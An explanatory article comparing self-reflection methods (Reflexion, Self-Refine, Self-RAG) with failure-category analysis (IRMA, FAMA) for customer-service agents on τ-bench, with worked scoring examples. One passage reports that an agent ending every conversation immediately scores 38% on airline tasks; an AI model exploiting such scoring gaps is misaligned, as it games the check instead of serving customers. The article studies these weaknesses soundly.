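# General self-reflection versus structured failure analysis in tool-using language model agents

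## Tool-using agents, τ-bench and how success is counted

A tool-using agent is a language model that calls functions, such as ones that query a database or cancel an order, and reads the results. Businesses now use such agents for customer service. The agent has to identify the customer, look up an order, apply the company's rules, ask for confirmation and change a record, often over a long conversation. It can go wrong at any of these steps. A developer who cannot or does not want to retrain the model can either tell the agent to check its own work or find out how it fails and fix those failures.

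General self-reflection means asking a model to critique and revise its own work without telling it which kinds of failure to look for. It takes little work from the developer because the same instruction can be used for a refund, a computer program or an essay. Structured failure analysis starts from trajectories, which are full records of the user messages, agent reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs in each run. A person or another model sorts the failed trajectories into named categories by cause, usually to choose a remedy for each category, called a targeted mitigation. For example, an agent that keeps breaking company policy might get a short checklist of the relevant rules before each step. Developers who can retrain the model can also teach it to recover from errors.

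Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) give an example of a failed conversation in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*. A simulated customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair from the same order for cheaper versions. The agent finds her account and order and tells her that she will save $14.18 on the pet bed and $27.46 on the chair. She agrees to the return and both exchanges. The agent then files the return, which changes the status of the whole order from "delivered" to "return requested". Store policy allows exchanges only on delivered orders, so the exchange fails with an error. The agent offers to transfer her to a human, and she declines.

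An agent told to check its work might have caught the conflict before filing the return if it had reread the policy. A developer who had read a batch of similar failures could have shown the agent the rule from the start. Mishra and colleagues take the second approach. They classify the error as a policy violation, and their method, IRMA, gives the agent relevant rules before it acts.

### Reflection within a run and between runs

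An agent can reflect during a run, or after a run has failed and before it retries the task. This timing matters a good deal in customer service.

An agent that reflects within a run gets no second attempt at the task. Mishra and colleagues built a version of this kind of reflection as a comparison for IRMA. Their system pauses the agent just before a tool call takes effect and has helper agents check the call. Helper agents are separate model calls that prepare or check information and do not act on the environment. One picks out the policy rules that apply to the customer's requests, and another compares the planned call with those rules and writes a verdict with reasons. The check runs only once per call because each round adds delay. Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026) used a looser form of reflection as a comparison for *FAMA*, a later method that chooses helpers according to each model's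 most common failures. They modelled it partly on Self-RAG, in which a model critiques its own drafts, and had the agent revise its intermediate outputs before giving a final response.

Reflection between runs requires a failed run first. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) had an agent attempt a task, write and store a critique if it failed, then try again with the critique in its prompt. In the household text game they used, the program reset the environment before each new trial. A shop has no such reset, and by the time anyone could write a critique of the Mei Davis conversation, the agent had filed the return and the customer had left.

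### ReAct and function calling

Whatever a developer adds to it, a tool-using agent usually runs in one of two ways. One is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a prompting method whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting". The agent writes a short thought, takes an action, reads the resulting observation, and repeats. In the Mei Davis example, a ReAct agent might first think that it needs her account before it can see her order. Its action would be to call the function find_user_id_by_name_zip with the arguments "Mei", "Davis" and "80217". The observation would be the identifier mei_davis_8935, which the agent can use in its next thought. Formally, ReAct expands the agent's set of possible actions to include any text. Writing a thought doesn't affect the outside world, but it adds to the context that the model reads before its next step.

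Reading real observations keeps an agent closer to the facts but does not ensure that it detects when it is stuck. The ReAct paper analyses a hand-labelled sample of answers to questions that require several Wikipedia pages. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures when the model reasoned without tools, and for none under ReAct. However, 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, including loops in which the agent kept repeating the same thought and action.

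Function calling uses a model's built-in format for tool calls and requires no written thought. The developer describes each function, and at every turn the model returns either a message to the user or a structured call. The account lookup in the Mei Davis conversation is such a call, consisting of a function name and three arguments with no explanation.

### How τ-bench works

Her conversation comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service on which both IRMA and FAMA were compared with reflection. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built it to test whether agents can deal with users, tools and company rules at the same time. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

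A language model plays the customer from a private script. In Mei Davis's script, she requests the return and the exchanges together. If she can have only one of them, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The customer model sees the conversation but not the tool calls. It generates its own wording, so two runs of the same task can go quite differently. It also makes mistakes. In the printed conversation, the customer asks for a "cheaper" pet bed and chair, although the script specifies the "cheapest" ones.

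The agent gets the company policy in its prompt and tools for reading and changing a database that it cannot otherwise see. The retail database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The tools enforce some rules by returning an error, as happened with the exchange, but the agent must apply others without that check. For example, an airline passenger's free baggage allowance varies with membership tier and cabin, yet the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt, the success rate of GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, fell by 22.4 percentage points on airline tasks but only 4.4 points on retail tasks, where common sense covers most of the rules.

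Each run scores 0 or 1. To earn a 1, the agent must leave the database in the same state as the answer key, and its messages must include every piece of information listed there. Mei Davis's task shows how strict this is. The only database change in the key is the return of the water bottle, because the return is worth $54.04 and the two exchanges together only $41.64. In the printed conversation, the failed exchange changed nothing, so the database ended up correct. Under the benchmark's rule, the run still scores 0 because the agent never mentioned the $54.04 and gave the two exchange savings separately, without the total of $41.64. A developer who saw only the 0 would miss all this, which is a fair argument for reading trajectories. The scoring can also be too lenient. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent may earn a 1 even if it breaks policy by filing a return without asking for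 confirmation.

The τ-bench paper tested function calling, ReAct and a variant of ReAct without thoughts. Function calling did best of the three with the strongest models, and GPT-4o solved 61.2% of retail tasks and 35.2% of airline tasks with it. Giving function-calling agents a tool for writing down thoughts did not help, and the paper suggests this may be because most models had not been trained to reason that way.

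The τ-bench paper did not test self-reflection. Citing Reflexion, it called the method "unrealistic as real-world agents only have one chance to serve the user". Three of the four people who wrote the paper had also worked on Reflexion. The objection is a good one against reflection between runs, but it does not apply to an agent that reconsiders a tool call before the call takes effect, because that agent is still on its first attempt. Reconsidering does make the customer wait longer.

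### Counting successes: pass^k and pass@k

An average success rate does not tell a company whether it can rely on an agent. If a thousand customers bring the same request, the agent should get it right each time. Yao and colleagues therefore proposed pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the chance that k independent runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent runs a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is:

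pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of these groups of k runs in which every run succeeded.

For a task with 3 successes in 5 runs, the fraction for k = 1 is 3/5, or 0.6. Five runs contain 10 different pairs, and 3 of those pairs consist of two successes, so k = 2 gives 0.3. They also contain 10 groups of three, of which only 1 is all successes, so k = 3 gives 0.1. No group of four or five runs can be all successes, so k = 4 and k = 5 both give 0. Raising 0.6 to the power k instead, which would give 0.36 for k = 2, produces an answer that is too high on average, because 0.6 is itself a noisy estimate from five runs.

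The measure distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose two agents each run ten tasks five times. Agent A succeeds in three of five runs on every task. Agent B succeeds in all five runs on six tasks and fails every run on the other four.

| | pass^1 | pass^3 | pass^5 | pass@3 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

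Both agents have a pass^1 of 0.6, but pass^5 is 0 for Agent A and 0.6 for Agent B. A company could give Agent B the six kinds of request it handles and send the rest to people. It could not safely leave Agent A unsupervised on any of them.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two. In the τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of retail runs, and its pass^8 was a little under 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2%. So it must have solved a good number of tasks almost every time and mostly failed on others.

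The last two columns of the table use an older measure, pass@k, the share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. It is estimated as 1 minus the average of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k runs in which every run failed. The two measures are equal at k = 1, but extra attempts can only raise pass@k and lower pass^k. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used pass@k for programming problems, where a program can run unit tests on every attempt and keep one that works. Its best model solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100 attempts when the tests were used to choose among them. When the choice was instead the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5%. Most of the gain from extra attempts therefore depended on having a reliable way to recognise a correct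 one.

A customer-service agent seldom has anything like a unit test, and it cannot try a refund five times and keep the best attempt. This affects how to read claims that reflection between runs helps. On the household game, Shinn and colleagues count a task as solved once any trial so far has succeeded, which is closer to pass@k than to pass^k. A method could score very well on that measure and still leave Agent A as erratic as before on its first try.

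### Faults in the tasks and the scoring

In some τ-bench tasks, the agent should refuse the request, for example when a customer demands a refund on a non-refundable ticket. If the answer key also requires no particular information, an agent can score 1 by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that ends every conversation immediately scores 38% on airline tasks and 6% on retail tasks. These scores are the same for pass^k at any k because the agent does the same thing every time. The 38% is higher than GPT-4o's original airline score and the 30% that GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort scored on the same 50 tasks in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). Unlike the agent that does nothing, an agent that tries to help can make a change it should have refused.

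Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 have faults such as wrong passenger details in the answer key, keys that contradict the policy, vague instructions, or flight dates already in the past. The top agent scores 83.1% on the remaining 26. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers published corrected tasks in March 2026 under the name τ³-bench and now mark the original repository as outdated.

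The airline set is also small, with only 50 tasks, so each task accounts for two percentage points. With five runs per task, a single failed run keeps a task from counting towards pass^5. A gap of two or four points in pass^5 between methods on the original airline tasks may therefore be due to one or two conversations, possibly on tasks with a faulty answer key.

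## The case for general self-reflection: Reflexion, Self-Refine and Self-RAG

A score of 0 on τ-bench shows that a run failed, but not which of its many messages and tool calls caused the failure. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights towards behaviour that earns reward, compensates by using many runs. Reflexion (Shinn et al.) proposed an approach that needs fewer runs, in which the model is guided by its own written critique of the failed run. The critique can identify one bad action among thirty and suggest a better one.

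Self-reflection also has practical advantages. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it works even with a model that developers can use but not retrain. Developers don't have to collect and categorize failures first, because the model describes each mistake as it occurs. People can read the critiques, and Shinn and colleagues suggest monitoring them to check an agent's intent before it uses a tool. They expect the approach to get better "as LLM capabilities improve", but concede that it depends on how well a model judges its own work and that success isn't guaranteed.

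### How Reflexion works

Reflexion has four parts. The actor is a language model that attempts the task, using ReAct in the household game. The evaluator, which may be an answer key, a hand-written rule, a set of tests or another call to a language model, scores the finished trajectory. The self-reflection model, also a language model, reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier critiques, then writes a new critique. The memory usually stores only the latest one to three critiques, because the models of the time could read only short prompts. The program adds these critiques to the actor's prompt on the next trial. The loop runs until the evaluator accepts a trajectory or the trials run out.

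The paper gives an example from ALFWorld, the household text game, in which the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first trial, the agent searches the drawers and then finds a mug on desk 1, where the same observation also lists a desk lamp. The agent picks up the mug, writes that it now needs a lamp, and tries to go to desk 1, where it already is. Nothing happens. It moves to desk 2, which has no lamp, writes that it has found one, and tries twice to switch it on before the trial ends in failure.

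In its critique, the agent writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It notes that the lamp was on desk 1 and plans to start there. In the second trial, the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

The critique is only half right, since the order of the search was not really the problem. The agent takes the mug first in the second trial too, but knowing where the lamp was helped it. The lamp's location was still correct because the program had put everything back in its place. In customer service, a stored critique would help the next customer only if it recorded something general, such as the rule that exchanges require a delivered order, rather than a detail like Mei Davis's order number.

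### Results, and what signalled the errors

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on household tasks, questions and programming. The evaluator had different information in each case.

| Test | What signalled an error | Without Reflexion | With Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks | The game's completion signal and a rule for stuck agents | about 75% | 97% |
| HotPotQA, 100 questions, GPT-4 with ReAct | The answer key | 39% | 51% |
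| HumanEval, Python | Tests written by the model | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, 50 hard problems in Rust | Tests written by the model | 60% | 68% |
| MBPP, Python | Tests written by the model | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| MBPP, Rust | Tests written by the model | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode, 40 hard problems in Python | Tests written by the model | 7.5% | 15.0% |

The ALFWorld program reports when a task is complete but not when an agent is stuck. The researchers therefore wrote a rule that ended a trial if the agent repeated an action and got the same response for more than three cycles, or if it took more than 30 actions. With this rule, Reflexion solved 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 trials. The ReAct agents used for comparison got the same retries but no critiques, and they stopped improving after about the sixth trial, so retries alone do not explain the gap. The rule is itself a small piece of failure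 analysis, though, because it detects two known ways that agents fail, looping and wandering.

HotPotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. After each attempt, the program compared the agent's answer with the key and returned whether it was correct. An agent could keep trying until it had failed three times in a row. Agents that retried without reflection never solved a question they had missed the first time, which seems to strongly support written critiques. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning Acting and Planning in Language Models* (2023) reports a similar ordering with GPT-3.5. ReAct answered 32% of questions correctly, taking the best of repeated ReAct samples raised this to 38%, and Reflexion reached 51%.

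But telling an agent that its answer is wrong can reveal the right one. One of the printed examples asks whether Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty has been a member of more bands. The agent answers Doherty and is told that this is incorrect. On the second trial, it counts seven bands for each man but still concludes that Craig has been in more, and is marked correct. Because there were only two possible answers, the agent could get the right one without understanding its mistake.

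Shinn and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the written reflection from that of the other feedback, using a version of the test that supplied the relevant passages. They first added the agent's previous trajectory to its prompt, then added a reflection, which raised accuracy by a further 8 percentage points. This is the better estimate of what the reflection contributes, though it comes from 100 questions.

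HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. The agent had no answer key, so GPT-4 wrote up to six tests for each function, ran its draft against them, reflected on any failures and revised the code before submitting it. Because it submitted only once, the paper counts the result as a single attempt. Of the Reflexion results, these are the closest to customer service, where an agent also has to get things right before it commits. However, the programming agent could run its drafts without limit, and a failed draft harmed nobody. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that functions that interact with outside services are hard to test this way, and a function that files a return is one of these.

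### Where Reflexion did not help

The clearest evidence that Reflexion needs an error signal comes from the 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 alone solved 30 of them, and full Reflexion solved 34. With reflection but no tests, the agent solved only 26. It could no longer tell whether its program was correct, so it kept editing and broke some programs that had worked. With tests but no written reflection, it solved 30, the same as GPT-4 alone. Neither part helped by itself, although the gain from full Reflexion and the loss from removing the tests were only four problems each, relative to GPT-4 alone.

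Bad tests also lowered Reflexion's score on MBPP, another set of short programming problems, where it did three points worse than plain GPT-4 in Python. About 16% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. In those cases the agent accepted the faulty program and stopped. A customer-service agent that wrongly approves its own tool call would fail in the same way, because nothing would prompt it to check again.

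WebShop, a simulated online shop, is closer in subject to τ-bench. The agent must find and buy a product that fits a customer's request. Shinn and colleagues ran Reflexion on 100 requests and stopped after four trials because the agent was not improving or writing useful critiques. They attribute this to the agent not exploring enough in a shop whose search engine requires varied and precise queries. In ALFWorld, by contrast, the observations show the agent which actions are possible.

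Later papers did find gains on WebShop. *DICE* (2025), which tests a way of choosing examples for an agent's prompt, reports success rates of 28% for ReAct and 35% for Reflexion. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), Reflexion raised the success rate from 19.5% to 28.8% with a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5. These gains are useful, but they leave most requests unsolved. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) did far better through training, bringing the same model to a success rate of 82.6% in *Depth Before Breadth*.

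Reflection within a run has also helped on WebShop. In *Reflect before Act* (2025), the agent reflects on its previous actions before taking the next one. This method beat ReAct by 32 percentage points on WebShop and about 7 on ALFWorld. A customer-service agent could use this kind of reflection, although a wrong click in WebShop is usually easy to undo until the agent buys something.

Shinn and colleagues also tried a weaker model, starchat-beta, on HumanEval. It averaged 0.26 over eight trials, both with and without Reflexion. They concluded that the ability to specify corrections emerges in stronger, larger models. But in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 12.8% on ALFWorld with ReAct and 21.8% with Reflexion, so size cannot be the whole explanation. The HumanEval agent has to write sound tests as well as good critiques,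 whereas an ALFWorld agent can gain a lot from remembering where it saw an object.

Reflexion's gains on HotPotQA also do not increase steadily with stronger models. With ReAct, Reflexion added 25 points for the older text-davinci-003 and 12 points each for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prediction that reflection improves as models do may still be right, but these three results do not establish it.

### Self-Refine: one model as writer and critic

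Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, removed the retry and the outside score. Their method is closer to editing. One model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it, using a separate prompt for each step. If M is the model, x the task, y the draft and fb the feedback, the loop is:

y₀ = M(p_gen, x)

fb_t = M(p_fb, x, y_t)

y_{t+1} = M(p_refine, x, y₀, fb₀, …, y_t, fb_t)

The three p terms are the prompts for drafting, criticising and revising. The last line includes all the earlier drafts and feedback so the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, at most four in the experiments, or when the feedback indicates the draft is good enough.

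In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. In its feedback, the model notes that the loop is slow and suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, which it then uses to rewrite the program. The feedback is useful because it identifies which part to change and how to change it. The model is prompted to provide both.

Madaan and colleagues tested three models on seven tasks. These are the GPT-4 results:

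| Task | Measure | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Making code faster | Programs improved, % | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables, % | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Solving maths word problems | Problems solved, % | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Inventing acronyms | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
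| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 given words | Coverage, % | 15.0 | 45.0 |

The two preference scores for conversation add up to 100, as they would in a direct vote between the versions, so a "gain" of 49 points means the judge chose the revised reply about three times out of four. The researchers used GPT-4 as a judge and also made some of the comparisons themselves, without knowing which version was which. They also checked whether the benefit came simply from generating more text, and human judges still preferred one refined output to all four plain drafts that ChatGPT had produced for the same task.

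The gains are largest when a draft's faults are easy to see. For example, a model can check a sentence against a list of required words and add the missing ones. Over three rounds, the average score on that task across the three models rose from 29.0 to 49.7, with more than half of the improvement in the first round. Errors are harder to spot in maths, where a chain of reasoning can look consistent and still contain one wrong step. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, and its maths score barely changed.

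When Madaan and colleagues told the models which maths answers were wrong, the gains grew. GPT-3.5, which had gained nothing from its own feedback, rose from 64.1% to 68.9%, and GPT-4 reached 93.8%. Their manual analysis of maths and coding examples also suggests that the models could follow a correct diagnosis but had trouble making one. Among the cases where Self-Refine failed to improve the draft, the feedback misplaced the error in 33% and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61%. In the other 6%, the model misapplied good feedback.

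Specific feedback also produced better results than generic feedback. When asked to reverse the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 when it revised without feedback. The differences were smaller when the task was to make code faster, with scores of 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

Self-Refine's prompts complicate the case for *general* reflection because they tell the model what to look for. They include examples of good feedback for each task, and the conversation prompt lists qualities to assess, such as whether the reply is informative and engaging. Madaan and colleagues describe their feedback as more structured than Reflexion's free-form critiques, though they did not need a collection of failed runs to produce it. A developer who prompted an agent to check the order status before each return would be doing something similar, and that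 prompt would already be partly a targeted mitigation.

Self-Refine also failed with a weaker model, Vicuna-13B. Vicuna wrote reasonable first drafts but often produced feedback in the wrong format. Even when it received good feedback, it tended to repeat the draft or generate a made-up conversation. When ChatGPT gave the feedback and revised the drafts, Vicuna's maths score rose from 24.2% to 40.5%, so a stronger model can make up for some of these weaknesses, though this requires running a second model.

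Better models still struggle to refine their own answers without feedback. *RefineBench* (2025) tested refinement on 1,000 problems from 11 fields and graded the answers with checklists. Most models gained little from five rounds of revising their own work but improved a good deal when given feedback. Models trained to reason at length struggled too, because they kept fixing only the aspects they had addressed at the start.

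### Self-RAG: training a model to mark its own sentences

Self-RAG often appears alongside these two methods, but it depends on training, so a developer cannot add it to an existing model with a prompt. It is also mainly for answering questions from documents. In ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and adds passages to the model's prompt, usually the same number every time, even if the question needs none or the passages are irrelevant. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to decide when to search and to grade both the passages and its own sentences.

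The model does this with reflection tokens, which are special items added to its vocabulary. It produces them as it would produce a word. There are four types:

| Token type | Question | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Would a search help here? | Yes, no, or continue with the current passage |
| IsRel | Is the passage relevant to the question? | Relevant or irrelevant |
| IsSup | Does the passage support the sentence? | Fully, partially or not at all |
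| IsUse | Is the response useful? | 1 to 5 |

To build the training data, Asai and colleagues first had GPT-4 assign these labels to roughly 4,000 to 20,000 examples of each type. They checked 20 examples per type by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on 80% to 95% of them, with the lowest agreement on usefulness. They then trained a smaller critic model, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, to reproduce the labels. It matched GPT-4 on about 94% of the Retrieve and IsSup labels, but on only 80% of the IsRel labels and 74% of the IsUse labels.

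The critic then processed about 150,000 questions and instructions with existing answers. Where it predicted that a search would help, the program inserted a retrieved passage, and the critic added its labels. The researchers then trained the main model to predict the answers and labels together, so it could produce its own reflection tokens and didn't need the critic when answering questions. The main model's judgments of what counts as support therefore imitate the critic's, which imitate GPT-4's.

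### How the tokens choose an answer

Self-RAG writes one sentence, or segment, at a time. When it decides to search, it retrieves several passages, five by default, and drafts a separate next sentence from each one. It then scores the drafts:

score = p(y_t | x, d, y_{<t}) + w_rel · s_rel + w_sup · s_sup + w_use · s_use

The first term is the probability the model assigns to the sentence y_t, given the question x, the passage d and the text so far. The s terms come from the probabilities of the reflection tokens, and the w terms are weights the developer can change without retraining. The default weights are 1 for relevance, 1 for support and 0.5 for usefulness.

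For relevance, s is the probability of "relevant" divided by the combined probability of "relevant" and "irrelevant". For support, it is the probability of "fully" plus half that of "partially", divided by the combined probability of all three values. For usefulness, the ratings from 1 to 5 count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and s is their average weighted by probability. Because s uses probabilities, a "fully supported" judgement counts for less when its probability is lower.

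Suppose the model has drafted one sentence from passage A and another from passage B, with these invented numbers:

| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Relevance | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Probability of full, partial and no support | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
| Support score | 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.80 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40 |
| Usefulness | 0.65 | 0.80 |
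| Total with default weights | 0.30 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.325 = 2.325 | 0.50 + 0.80 + 0.40 + 0.40 = 2.10 |

Draft A wins because its passage supports it, even though the model gave B's wording a higher probability. If the developer set the support weight to zero, A would score 1.525 and B 1.70, and B would win. In the full method, the program keeps the two best sequences after each sentence and chooses between them at the end. It can also discard any sentence that the model marks as unsupported.

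### What Self-RAG achieved on questions

The 13-billion-parameter Self-RAG model answered 55.8% of questions correctly on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. ChatGPT scored 50.8% with retrieval and 29.3% without it. Self-RAG also beat ChatGPT at checking public health claims (74.5% to 70.1%). ChatGPT did better on TriviaQA's trivia questions (74.3% to 69.3%) and on school science questions (75.3% to 73.1%).

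A fairer comparison is with a Llama 2 model trained on the same questions and answers, but without reflection tokens and with retrieved passages provided only during testing. The 7-billion-parameter Self-RAG model beat it by 54.9% to 48.7% on PopQA and by 72.4% to 64.3% on health claims. On ASQA, which requires long answers with citations, the two were about equal in correctness, at 30.0 and 31.0. But Self-RAG scored 66.9 for citation precision, which measures whether the cited passage fully supports the claim, while the other model scored 5.0.

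Self-RAG is particularly good at tying claims to evidence. When Asai and colleagues raised the weight on evidential support, citations became more precise but the writing became less fluent. Only 2% of Self-RAG's correct answers did not appear in any retrieved passage, compared with 15% to 20% for the other models tested. This makes it attractive to a company that wants its agent to quote policy accurately.

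### Self-RAG in conversation

These tests used single questions. In a conversation, a question such as "and how long does that take?" makes sense only given the earlier turns, and the model may have already retrieved a passage that answers it. In *Learning When to Retrieve, What to Rewrite, and How to Respond*, Roy, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested how well the Self-RAG labels work in conversations.

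A critic trained on the original single-question data matched GPT-4's labels on whether a passage supported the response 58% of the time for single questions and 35% in conversations. Agreement on usefulness fell from 69% to 46%. In conversations, the critic matched GPT-4's choice between searching, not searching and continuing with earlier evidence only 28% of the time, worse than picking one of the three at random.

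Roy and colleagues then trained a critic on both single questions and conversations. Its accuracy in conversations was 61% for support, 80% for usefulness and 63% for the three-way choice. They used it to train a conversational version of Self-RAG, which also summarises the conversation before it searches. Crowd workers rated the responses from 1 to 5 on three sets of conversations:

| Conversations | Base model without retrieval | Self-RAG | Conversational version |
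|---|---|---|---|
| QReCC | 4.08 | 3.50 | 4.20 |
| UltraChat | 3.95 | 4.00 | 4.46 |
| MT-Eval | 3.49 | 3.84 | 4.23 |

The QReCC row shows the risk of moving a self-critic to a new setting without retraining it. Self-RAG did worse on QReCC than its base model, Mistral 7B, did without retrieval. The conversational version did better than the base model, but only slightly.

The new version also learned to reuse evidence. With earlier passages in view, it searched on 54% of QReCC turns instead of 98%, but the score for how well the passages supported its responses fell from 0.87 to 0.79. *Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Conversational Systems* (2024) used a simpler method, in which a separate gate decides whether each turn needs a search. Response quality stayed about the same, which suggests that a conversational system can often skip the search without much loss.

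### From sentences to database changes

In all these tests, Self-RAG's final output was text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly classes the method under adaptive retrieval, as a way of learning when to look something up. Part of this also applies to a customer-service agent, which has to decide when to reread the policy or fetch an order again. Its statements about prices and rules should also match what the tools returned. A support check could have compared the prices the agent quoted to Mei Davis ($14.18 and $27.46) with the product records.

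Choosing between drafts transfers less easily to tool calls. Self-RAG can write five sentences and discard four because an unused sentence has no effect. A customer-service agent could choose only between proposed calls, which it would have to judge before seeing any result. The HumanEval agent in Reflexion, by contrast, could run its drafts before judging them.

None of the four tokens indicates whether an action is allowed or what it will rule out later. The return of Mei Davis's water bottle would probably have passed all of them, because her order record was relevant, she had explicitly asked for the return, and filing it was useful to her. None would have shown that the return ruled out the exchanges. To catch that, an agent needs to connect a rule about exchanges with a side effect of returns, and a model trained to match sentences with passages has had no practice at this. The prompted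 baseline in the FAMA experiments, which was modelled partly on Self-RAG, lacks the trained tokens and their probabilities, so its results don't show how well Self-RAG itself would do with tools.

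## The case for diagnosing failures by category: IRMA and FAMA

Mei Davis's agent had the rule about exchanges in its prompt from the first message but broke it. Mishra and colleagues see this as typical. In their account, agents in long conversations fail in a few recurring ways, mostly because they lose track of information they already have, such as a policy rule or half of the customer's request. An agent in a shop has to act on limited information, and each action changes something. Mishra and colleagues argue that it is better to give the agent the missing information before it decides than to criticise its decision afterwards.

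Saeidi and colleagues add that the most common failures differ from model to model, so no fixed set of helpers will suit them all. They focus mainly on open models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, which a company can run on its own computers to save money or protect customers' privacy. These models can take in only a limited amount of text, and every extra checklist uses up some of that space. A developer should therefore find out which errors a model makes most often and add only the helpers that address them.

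Other studies also find recurring failures. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) sorts the 104 failures in its 204 runs by cause. One cause is "failed self-refinement", in which the model cannot learn from its errors and repeats the same failed steps until it runs out of attempts. Some agents that already reflect therefore still get stuck. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, supports the claim that failures differ by model, since each model tested had its own characteristic pattern. It is less clear that these differences are large enough to need different remedies, and FAMA's own results on this are mixed.

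### Reading GPT-4o's failures

To find the error types behind IRMA, Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4o play both the agent and the customer on every τ-bench task, with up to five runs per task. They used both ReAct and function calling. Human evaluators then read the conversations and sorted the errors by cause. Sorting them by effect, such as "the agent exchanged the wrong item", would be less useful to a developer, because the agent may have misunderstood the customer or misread the order, and these need different fixes.

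| Error type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User instruction hallucination | The simulated customer departs from its script | Mei Davis asks for "cheaper" items instead of the "cheapest" |
| Agent hallucination | The agent's response is wrong or incomplete | The agent processes only some of the items the customer listed |
| Domain policy violation | The agent breaks a company rule | The agent tries to exchange items from an order that no longer has "delivered" status |
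| Contextual misinterpretation | The agent misses what the customer means and picks the wrong tool | The customer wants to "return" an item and get a different one, and the agent files a plain return |

The first type is a fault in the test rather than the agent, because real customers have no script to depart from. They do misstate what they want, though, and an agent can at least ask when something seems wrong.

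Mishra and colleagues explain the other three types in much the same way. As a conversation grows, the model retains less of it and follows its instructions less closely. This is plausible, but the evaluators read transcripts, which show what an agent did but not why.

The researchers then had prompt engineers rewrite the customers' messages by hand to include relevant policy rules and tools, and the agent completed the task in most cases. A person may have an advantage over an automatic helper here, because someone who has read the failed conversation already knows which rule to add.

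### What IRMA adds to the prompt

IRMA stands for Input-Reformulation Multi-Agent, and it automates this rewriting. Three modules add information to the customer's message before the agent reads it:

- **Memory** stores the customer's earlier messages, so that an agent busy with a return does not forget that the customer also wanted an exchange. It does not use a language model.
- **Constraints** is a helper agent that writes a short checklist of the policy rules relevant to the message. If the customer is only answering the agent's question, it returns "None".
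- **Tool suggestion** is a helper agent that lists the most relevant tools with a one-line explanation of each. This is meant for cases where tools have similar names, such as search_direct_flight and search_onestep_flight.

The agent also gets a new system prompt, FACT (follow-up question acting). Mishra and colleagues had noticed that ReAct agents often call a tool too early, get an error, and only then ask the customer for the missing details. Under FACT, the agent must ask first, and may call a tool only when it has real values to enter and the rules on the checklist are satisfied. If the customer gives a placeholder such as "XXX", the agent must ask for the actual value. If a customer wants a refund for three passengers but the reservation lists two, the agent must point this out and ask about it.

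Mei Davis's request shows how much would depend on the checklist. Her message mentions a return and two exchanges, so a helper would probably list the rule that returns and exchanges both require a delivered order. That rule alone would not have prevented the failure, because the order's status was "delivered" when she asked. The checklist would also need to include the sentence saying that a return changes the status to "return requested". Even then, the agent would have to work out that filing the return first would block the exchanges, although IRMA makes this easier by placing the relevant sentences close together.

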